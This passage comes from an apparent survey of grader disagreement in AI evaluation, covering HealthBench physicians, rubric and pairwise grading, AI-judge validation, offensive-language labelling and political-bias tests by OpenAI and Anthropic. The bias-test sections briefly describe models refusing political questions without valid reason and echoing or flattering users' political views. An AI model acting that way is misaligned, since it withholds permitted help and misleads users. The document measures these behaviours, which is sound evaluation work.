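The physician's share measures general leniency. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks criteria as met only about 7 percentage points more often. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 points. Replacing or retraining the strictest and most lenient graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

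The criterion's share of the variance reflects how much easier some criteria are to meet than others, so it can be large even when physicians agree. If every reply met one criterion and none met another, the criterion would explain all the variance even if the physicians agreed every time. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore separately analyzed whether physicians disagreed on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.

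They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise. Physicians may react differently to a particular case, or one physician may judge the same case differently on different days. But the 81.8% must also include differences between replies that physicians agree on. If one reply clearly tells the user to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't, the two replies get different labels even when all the physicians agree about each one.

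We can estimate the size of this effect from the study's figures. Two physicians judging the same case differ about 22% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.11. Subtracting the part due to physicians' general leniency leaves about 0.106, or 58% of the total variance. So of the 81.8%, perhaps 58 points are disagreement about particular cases and the other 23 or so are real differences between replies. Disagreement about particular cases is still by far the largest part, but calling the whole 81.8% noise would overstate it.

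Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted which cases the physicians would disagree on. No medical specialty stood out after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They built a model that used features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, it identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Physicians disagreed more often about borderline replies than about clearly good or bad ones, but this is partly true by definition, because the study measured a reply's quality by how many of the same physicians had passed it.

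### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern came from a smaller set of 8,526 cases, in which physicians had separately classified the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. For example, a user might ask whether a dose is safe without mentioning that the patient is a child, which a follow-up question would clear up. Another user might give every relevant detail but ask about a treatment on which the medical evidence is divided.

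| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. They are 0.39 (28.0/72.0) when information is missing or ambiguous and 0.15 (13.2/86.8) when there is no uncertainty, so the first is about 2.55 times the second. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, although the interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

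This is surprising if one expects doctors to disagree most where medicine is least certain. A likely explanation is that the physicians were judging a reply rather than answering the medical question themselves. Two physicians who favour different treatments can agree that a good reply should explain that the evidence is divided. When information is missing, each physician may imagine a different patient and so judge the reply differently.

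Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of the agreement ceiling is structural. But supplying missing information could reduce disagreement more than that figure suggests. Physicians split on about 19% of these 8,526 cases. If the conversations with missing or ambiguous information had the same rate of splits as those with no uncertainty, the total would fall to about 13%, removing almost a third of the splits. That assumes the missing information caused the disagreement, but conversations in which people leave things out may also differ in other ways. To test the assumption, an evaluator would have to add the information and have physicians grade the replies again.

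The study's main weakness is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so a split is usually one against one. Nobody graded the same case twice, so, as with GDPval, the data can't separate a physician's inconsistency from a lasting disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might account for 20–40% of the leftover variance, but they base this on the pathologists who often changed their diagnosis of atypia on a second look, and judging written advice may be quite different. They also had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded, so they could have missed a real benefit from having, say, cardiologists judge advice about hearts.

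OpenAI's AI grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute its limited score mainly to the physicians' disagreement rather than to the model. They may be right, but equal agreement doesn't show that the model's score is as high as it could be. If physicians make mistakes the way GDPval's graders might, a better grader could agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

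### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

A rubric breaks a judgement into parts, so a developer can see which requirement a reply missed. Developers also use rubrics to train models. A pairwise comparison doesn't require a list of criteria, so a lawyer who couldn't write down everything that makes a memo good can still say which of two memos to send to a client.

But winning or losing a comparison doesn't establish whether a deliverable is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including the roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the expert thought GPT-5's version was better. A win rate counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one equally as losses, though the difference would matter to a company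 deciding whether to use the model.

A rubric can miss what its writers didn't think of. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark with a median of 55 criteria per task. When Harvey asked legal experts to choose between two otherwise comprehensive pieces of work, invented content was one of the main deciding factors. The rubrics had no general way to penalise it, since nobody can list in advance every false statement a model might make. Artificial Analysis, which runs a version of the benchmark, worked with Harvey to add a separate check for invented content. One AI judge lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another tries to dismiss each accusation. If a serious accusation survives, the task scores zero. The check ignores citations of case law, so a memo could still rest on a precedent that doesn't exist.

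Grading errors also add up over a long rubric. Work passes one of Harvey's tasks only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, and these errors are independent. A flawless memo would then pass all 55 criteria only 0.99⁵⁵, or about 58%, of the time. Averaging over three judges, as Artificial Analysis does, makes the score steadier but doesn't fix this. With partial credit, the memo would lose only one point in a hundred, but a memo that got one crucial thing wrong could still score high.

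Rubrics still depend on subjective judgement. Three AI models classified about 70% of HealthBench's criteria as normative, meaning that they require an evaluation rather than a fact or a procedure, though the models agreed with each other only moderately. Someone also has to choose the criteria and their weights. A HealthBench criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points, so two groups of physicians with different priorities could write rubrics that rank the same replies differently.

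Agreement was 77.5% in HealthBench and 71% in GDPval, but this doesn't show that rubrics are more reliable, because the tasks and experts differ and chance accounts for much of the gap. Under the two-outcome simplification, GDPval's kappa would be about 0.42 if its graders had chosen the model's work half the time, and about 0.30 if they had chosen it 29% of the time. HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 lies between these. A fair comparison would need the same experts to judge the same work both ways.

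In the meantime, it seems sensible to use each method for what it does best. Artificial Analysis does this in AA-Briefcase, a test of business projects that last several weeks. It uses rubrics to check requirements that a submission either meets or doesn't, and pairwise comparison to judge the depth of the analysis and the quality of the presentation. It then combines the results into one rating, so someone still has to decide how much good presentation should count relative to correct numbers.

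### When an AI grader can replace a person

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use AI graders instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object to how researchers usually justify this. Kappa measures agreement within a group, but researchers need to know how an AI grader compares with the human group. Accuracy against a majority vote ignores individual graders' judgments. There is also no rule for deciding whether, for example, 66% agreement is good enough.

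Their test measures whether using the AI grader would be better than recruiting another person. At least three people and the AI label the same 50–100 items. The evaluator then sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the AI's label or that person's is closer to the other people's labels.

Suppose three physicians and an AI grader judge 100 replies. The AI and physician A give the same verdict on 80 of them. On the other 20, physicians B and C side with the AI 12 times and with A 8 times. The AI is therefore at least as good as A on 92 replies, and A is at least as good as the AI on 88. The evaluator repeats the comparison for B and then for C, each time using the other two physicians as the reference. Calderon and colleagues call the average of the AI's three results the average advantage probability, the chance that the AI's label is as good as or better than that of a randomly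 chosen person.

A lead of 92 to 88 could easily be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. The procedure therefore includes a statistical test. Because the AI is cheaper and faster, the procedure also doesn't require it to beat people outright. An evaluator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for those savings, and should presumably give up less for medical advice than for sorting customer reviews.

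Calderon and colleagues tested six language models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. This shows that AI can often grade well enough, but not that a particular combination will, because trying many gives more chances for one to pass. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also old now, and current ones may well do better.

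The test needs three people's labels for each item. GDPval's design provides them, but most HealthBench cases have only two. An AI grader that passes would also need retesting when the work changes. GDPval's AI grader was less reliable when grading strong OpenAI models than weak ones, so a grader might pass a test on last year's deliverables but do badly on this year's.

Passing the test shows that the AI grader agrees with the group as well as a person would, not that the group is right. An AI that catches a drug interaction all the physicians missed will lose marks. When experts reasonably disagree, a grader that sides with the majority also looks better than someone who holds the minority view. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account, and another that compares the AI with a single trusted expert.

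## Offensive and unsafe language, where raters differ by outlook

The same remark can offend one reader and not another, so two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may have no shared standard to appeal to. Physicians who disagree about health advice can at least both appeal to what is good for the patient. Companies still want labels for such remarks, to test whether chatbots reply safely and to train classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as toxic and non-toxic. Typically only three to five people label each item, and a majority vote decides the label.

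### 104 opinions on each conversation

If three people split 2–1 over whether a chatbot's reply is safe, the dissenter may have been careless or may sincerely disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels per item for *DICES Dataset* so that researchers could study such differences. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one part of the dataset, 123 Americans of different ages and racial or ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of them.

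The researchers removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 raters' verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". The researchers also had a trust and safety expert label each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

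Inattention may explain part of this gap, because someone who skimmed the conversations would probably answer "no" to everything, which counts as "safe". Random slips are a less likely explanation, since they would mostly cancel out among 104 people. The experts, who also write the company's rating guidelines, may have applied them more strictly than ordinary users would. A company would choose the experts' labels to enforce its policy and the crowd's to learn how users react.

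Some of the disagreement among individual raters is surely noise. Suppose a rater accidentally answers "yes" to 2% of the questions. With 16 questions per conversation, that rater would mark 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of harmless conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and badly designed tasks.

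The dataset also doesn't show clearly which groups agree most among themselves. Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure of reliability, but white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues use age, gender and race as proxies for experiences that are hard to measure directly, so people in the same group may still have very different outlooks.

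### Raters' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' outlook directly. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts contained swearwords, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. One of the prejudiced posts read, "Where is white history month?" The participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including the racist beliefs scale, which measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

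The table gives correlations between people's beliefs and how offensive they found two of the kinds of post. A correlation of 1 would mean that the belief and the offensiveness rating always rise together, −1 that one always falls as the other rises, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

| Belief or outlook | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | not significant |
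| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | not significant |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |

Conservative raters tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did, and the swearwords more offensive. This is good evidence that raters with different outlooks object to different things, because neither carelessness nor a general tendency to be strict or lenient would produce this pattern.

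Race predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts much less well than racist beliefs did. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. Given the group sizes, this difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, so race explains about 1% of the variation in people's average ratings, compared with 26% for the racist beliefs scale. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to. An evaluator who balances raters by race may therefore still get an unbalanced range of opinions.

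The strongest correlations arise partly because the questionnaire and the ratings measure nearly the same opinion. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to see racism in a post that makes light of it. Averaging each person's ratings over five posts also removes much of the noise, so beliefs would predict a single rating less well. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post and only one question for each belief. People who scored high on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but support for unrestricted speech no longer had a significant effect on those ratings.

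A classifier trained on such labels may pick up the outlook of the people who supplied them. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial system for scoring toxicity, on the anti-Black posts. Its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot study.

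### Keep the disagreement or reduce it

If ratings depend on outlook, a majority vote discards the views of whichever outlook has fewer raters. Many researchers therefore want dataset makers to keep every rater's answer and to use the disagreement in training and evaluation. This position is called perspectivism, and its supporters often call the disagreement human label variation. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, count Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022) among those supporters. Basile and colleagues call attempts to minimise disagreement and "fix" datasets a gross oversimplification. Perspectivists believe that dataset makers can't find the correct answers to questions of value by counting votes, but they can still believe that such answers exist.

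Others reply that perspectivists risk preserving mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, agree that evaluators should keep disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experiences. But they object to treating every answer as equally valid, because any set of labels contains some errors. They recommend training raters, keeping tasks short and running a small pilot first. If raters disagree in the pilot, the evaluator can find out whether the instructions were unclear or the task depends on personal judgement.

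Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement too far. They retell the story of researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using detailed rules designed to make raters agree. The raters agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an opinion few viewers would share. The rules had replaced the question of how violent a programme seems with one that was easier to answer consistently.

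So the two sides mostly disagree about how much of the variation is error. One way to estimate this is to ask the same people the same question twice.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, using a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The dataset includes about 100,000 labels from people who had seen the same comment more than once. They assumed that each person has a usual answer to each comment and sometimes departs from it by accident or on a whim.

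On comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure:

2p(1 − p) = 0.291, so p ≈ 0.177

Now suppose that 6 of 10 people call a comment toxic. Let s be the share whose usual answer is "toxic". The observed 60% consists of people who gave that usual answer, plus people who usually say "not toxic" but departed from it:

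0.60 = 0.823s + 0.177(1 − s), so s ≈ 0.65

Removing the inconsistency turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

The share of disagreement that is noise varies between tasks. For credibility ratings of climate science articles, a system that always gave the most popular answer would match 49.1% of individual labels. This rises to 62.6% after Gordon and colleagues correct for inconsistency, which suggests that noise caused about 27% of the mismatches. For adult content ratings of web pages, the figure rises only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so noise caused about 2% of the mismatches.

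These estimates are rough. Nobody had rated the climate articles twice, so Gordon and colleagues estimated inconsistency from patterns in the labels. When they used the same method on the adult content, noise appeared to cause about 21% of the mismatches instead of 2%. Repeating a question also can't reveal a lasting misunderstanding that better instructions could correct. A rater who thinks "toxic" means "contains swearwords" will give the same wrong answer every time.

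But instructions don't always help. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. In another study they cite, expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. These moderators presumably knew their forum's rules much better than a newly hired rater would. Good instructions seem worth the effort, but there is little reason to expect them to remove most of the disagreement about offensive language.

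### Scoring a classifier against individual people

Gordon and colleagues also tested a popular toxicity classifier from around 2020. They used the same ranking measure that Krause and colleagues used for eye photographs, on which guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.973 against the majority labels, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but 0.726 against estimates of the answers each person would usually give.

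Much of this drop came from comments that a minority found toxic. The classifier caught 83% of the comments that the majority called toxic, but only 50% of individual "toxic" answers. If 3 people in 10 call a comment toxic, a system that labels it non-toxic is counted as correct under majority vote, even though those three people disagree with it.

A perfect predictor of the majority answer would score only 0.734 on the same test. A system that ranked comments by how many people object to them could score higher, because the majority predictor outputs only yes or no. But a newer classifier that matched the majority perfectly would barely improve the score. For comparison, when the task is to identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a perfect majority predictor would match 99.7% of people's usual answers.

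### Predicting the distribution of answers

An evaluator can also ask a system to predict how many people will object. The target is then the distribution of the raters' answers, often called a soft label, and a common way to score the prediction is cross-entropy:

H = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of raters who called the remark offensive, and q is the probability that the system gave to that answer. Lower scores are better. Suppose 6 of 10 raters say "offensive", so p is 0.60. A system that predicts 0.60 gets 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.67, which is the best possible score for this remark. A system that predicts 0.99 gets 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 4.605, or about 1.85. Both systems are right under majority vote, but the second gave a probability of only 0.01 to the answer that four raters chose.

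Cross-entropy also has oddities, and Leonardelli and colleagues stopped using it for their 2025 competition on learning from disagreement. For yes-or-no questions, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer. A third prediction, 0.21, shows how the two measures can conflict.

| Predicted probability of "offensive" | Majority vote | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
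|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | right | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99 | right | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.21 | wrong | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The predictions 0.99 and 0.21 are equally far from the actual share of 0.60, but cross-entropy gives 0.21 a much better score, even though it mistakes the majority for a minority, because it heavily penalises near-certainty. That may suit an evaluator if overconfidence is dangerous, but otherwise the distance from the actual share is easier to interpret.

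EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?* describes the latest competition on offensive content, which asked systems to detect sexism in memes and short videos. The competition received 1,306 sets of predictions from 122 teams, and the organisers presented the results at a conference in September 2026. They scored systems against both majority labels and the distribution of raters' answers. On whether a meme is sexist, an answer became the majority label only if more than three raters chose it. The organisers left memes without such a majority out of the majority-label scoring, which excluded some of the most disputed cases.

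The two kinds of scoring can favour different systems. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, trained a system to predict distributions. On the basic question, it came fourth when scored against distributions but fourteenth when scored against the majority labels. They had turned every probability above 0.5 into a "yes", so a better cut-off might have raised the second ranking.

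Predicting the distribution was still hard. On whether a sexist meme endorses or condemns sexism, Fasulo and colleagues came fourth with a normalised score of 0.43. Giving every meme the same typical distribution scored 0.28, according to *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026). The organisers also supplied recordings of people's brain activity, heart rate and eye movements as they looked at the content. Fasulo and colleagues ran a simple statistical test on the brain recordings and found almost no useful information about the labels.

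### Predicting each rater's answer

A distribution shows how many people object, but not who they are. Some systems therefore predict each rater's answer separately, usually from that person's earlier labels. Adding up these predictions gives a distribution, and the top three systems in the 2025 competition produced theirs this way.

One of that competition's four datasets was about irony, which also divides readers, though none was about offensive language. The irony dataset contained nearly 19,000 replies from Twitter and Reddit, each with about five raters. The best system predicted individual raters' answers wrongly 28.9% of the time. It was the only system significantly better than always giving the most common answer, which was wrong 31.6% of the time.

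Systems did far better on two small datasets in which the same four people labelled every item. In one, they judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The best system's average error on that dataset was 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the simple rule. But the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations of their answers, which most datasets don't have.

The winning system, built on a large language model, improved a lot when given examples of a person's earlier answers but hardly at all when given demographic details. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs predict ratings much better than race does, since earlier answers contain evidence about a person's beliefs. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity did improve a smaller model. Everyone in the test had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues couldn't measure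 how well the systems would predict new people's answers.

### Choosing a jury

A website still has to decide whether to remove a comment. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the evaluator choose whose predicted opinions settle the question:

1. The evaluator allocates seats on a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four racial or ethnic groups.
2. The system fills the seats with raters from the dataset who fit the description.
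3. It predicts how each of them would label the new comment and combines the predictions.
4. It repeats this with other raters who fit the same seats, so that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals.

Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. If the group makes up a fifth of the raters, the overall share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, and the comment stays up. If the evaluator gives the group half the jury seats, perhaps because the comment is about them, the share rises to 55% and the comment comes down, even though no one's opinion has changed. The system can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

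Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original group of raters. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. The system that predicted each juror's ratings was off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone.

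A majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, depending on who signed up as a rater. Jury learning makes the choice of whose opinions count visible, but it doesn't determine which jury is right. An evaluator could keep changing the jury's makeup until it gave the desired verdict, and Gordon and colleagues claim progress only for well-intentioned users. The jurors are also simulated, so if the system predicts a small group's opinions badly, giving that group more seats gives more weight to those bad predictions.

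### How many raters a benchmark needs

All these methods depend on having enough raters. Suppose 60% of a large population would call a remark offensive. An evaluator who asks only three randomly chosen people gets the opposite majority if none or one of them says "offensive":

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352

The majority label would therefore come out the other way about 35% of the time. More raters help, but slowly.

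| Raters | Majority says "not offensive" | Typical error in the measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28 points |
| 5 | 32% | 22 points |
| 11 | 25% | 15 points |
| 25 | 15% | 10 points |
| 101 | 2% | 5 points |

If 90% of the population found a remark offensive, the majority of three raters would be wrong only about 3% of the time. Small groups of raters are therefore adequate for obvious insults but unreliable for disputed remarks.

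Error in the measured share also limits how accurate any system's predicted distribution can appear. In the irony dataset, the best system's prediction differed from the measured share by about 21 percentage points on average. But if 30% of a population would call a reply ironic, the share among five random raters would differ from 30% by about 17 points on average, so even a system that predicted the true share would appear to make large errors.

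Evaluators have limited budgets, so they have to choose between more raters per item and more items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes how Google researchers simulated this choice using real data on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness across 21 countries and job-related tweets. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. For each combination, they checked whether a benchmark could reliably detect a real difference between two models.

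They found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and that evaluators often need more than 10. The best balance between items and raters depends on the score. Evaluators who only compare models with the majority answer generally gain more from adding items, because errors in individual labels tend to average out over a large test. Those who want to score predictions of the whole range of opinion need more raters per item.

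This need not be expensive. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) report in *Forest vs Tree* that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. With that many raters, 1,000 ratings cover fewer than 100 items. A benchmark that small might reliably rank two models on the remarks it contains but still omit whole kinds of offensive language, such as slurs against a particular group.

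Adding raters also can't correct for recruiting an unrepresentative group. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 29% of the raters were conservative. If half of a website's users are conservative, hiring ten times as many raters in the same way would make the average rating more precise but still underrepresent conservatives.

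## Political and moral questions

A perfectly representative group of raters could show what share of people think the death penalty is wrong, but not whether it is wrong or whether that question has a correct answer. Philosophers disagree about both, and their views lead to different ways of scoring an AI system's reply.

### Whether there is a right answer to find

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. On this view, lasting disagreement may show only that a question is hard, or that some people have an interest in getting it wrong. A realist would say that defenders of slavery were mistaken even where most voters agreed with them.

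J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral disagreement counts against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Scientists disagree because they lack evidence about a world they share, but he thought moral codes mostly reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not because they have discovered that it is right. A realist can reply that this explains where the belief came from but not whether it is true, since people also learn their astronomy from the society around them. An evaluator could in principle write an answer key for moral questions only if the realists are right, and even then couldn't determine the answers by majority vote.

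In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to treating "there is no right answer" as the safe default, arguing that it is itself a moral position. Someone who thinks abortion is neither wrong nor permissible disagrees with both sides, and needs a moral argument just as they do. Someone who merely can't decide between the two sides should conclude "I don't know". By Dworkin's argument, a chatbot that answers "there's no right answer, it depends on your values" has made a claim that could be false, even though it may sound neutral. It would claim much less by answering "people disagree, and I'm not sure who is right".

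Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defends the idea that two people can disagree without either being at fault. Suppose Ann believes that oysters are delicious and Ben believes that they aren't. It seems that one of them must be mistaken, because if oysters are delicious, Ben's belief is false, and if they aren't, Ann's is. Kölbel avoids this conclusion by making truth relative to a perspective, so that people make a mistake only if they believe something that isn't true from their own perspective. Ann and Ben can then both be free of error. If they disagreed about a matter of fact, one of them would have to be wrong, because truth on such matters doesn't vary between perspectives.

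John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), makes the truth of a claim depend on who is assessing it. For example, a ten-year-old who loves fish sticks calls them tasty, but at twenty can't stand them. On MacFarlane's view, the adult should take back the earlier claim because it is false by the adult's current taste.

These standard examples concern taste, and treating the death penalty the same way is a further step. If that step is sound, Kölbel's view implies that an evaluator should grade a reply against the perspective of whoever gives it, which is awkward for a chatbot because it may not have a perspective. On MacFarlane's view, two graders with different values could both be right to give the same reply opposite grades. A score would then mean little unless the evaluator stated whose values it used, as an evaluator does when choosing a jury of raters.

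Some disputes are about the concepts themselves. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) uses democracy as an example. One person judges a democracy mainly by whether citizens can remove their government, another by whether everyone has an equal chance to lead, and a third by how actively people take part. Each has reasons, and no neutral rule determines how much each criterion should count. If a chatbot has to say which of two countries is more democratic, an evaluator can't settle the answer by supplying a definition, because the definition is what people dispute. The evaluator could still check whether the chatbot states its definition and applies it correctly.

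Most political questions also contain factual ones. For example, whether the death penalty deters murder is an empirical question, and a reply can get the evidence wrong regardless of which moral view of the death penalty is right.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

AI developers avoid the dispute by scoring how a model handles a political question rather than which side it takes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five prompts, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative prompt begins with a complaint that the country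 is being invaded.

An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five axes.

| Axis | What the grader penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
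| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side |
| Political refusals | Declining to engage without a valid reason |

The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). The models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Even the reference replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour didn't score zero.

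The charged liberal prompts affected the models more than the charged conservative ones. The models may have a political leaning, or the liberal prompts may simply be more provocative, since the two prompts on a topic don't make equivalent points. On family values, the charged liberal prompt accuses conservatives of stripping women of basic rights, while the charged conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into not wanting children.

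OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. But most conversations are not about politics. If one reply in 100 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of political replies were biased.

The test's standard comes from OpenAI's own rules for how its models should behave. The company wrote the prompts, the reference replies and the grading instructions, and the grader is one of the models under test. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that the test doesn't match the company's talk of objectivity. The axes support this objection, because several concern manners, such as whether the model flatters or belittles the user, and a reply could pass all five and still misstate the crime rate.

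### Paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares a model's replies to 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. One prompt might ask for a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for a case for the Republicans'. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also records whether replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

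Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and said that three outside organisations were helping with a broader review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. The leading models now score so high that the test can hardly distinguish them.

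Even-handedness in this sense is measured by comparing the two essays in a pair, so a model can score well by writing two equally one-sided essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4, which did so in 31% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46%. A user who sees only one essay of the pair might call Gemini's reply biased. Claude's caveats might annoy a user who asked for a persuasive essay.

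When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, the two agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness verdicts. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Correcting for chance makes both figures less impressive. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 92% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.56 and 85% a kappa of about 0.17. The kappa for human graders is especially rough because their exercise may have had a different mix of pairs.

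The largest disagreement between the AI graders concerned Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders applied different standards of even-handedness despite having the same instructions.

AI graders could also agree because they share a slant, which only people with different politics would notice. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors had Americans judge models' replies on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias, which is stronger evidence than complaints from one party would be, though it still measures perception. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.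 An evaluator could test this by showing each description to people who hold the view.

### When one side has the facts wrong

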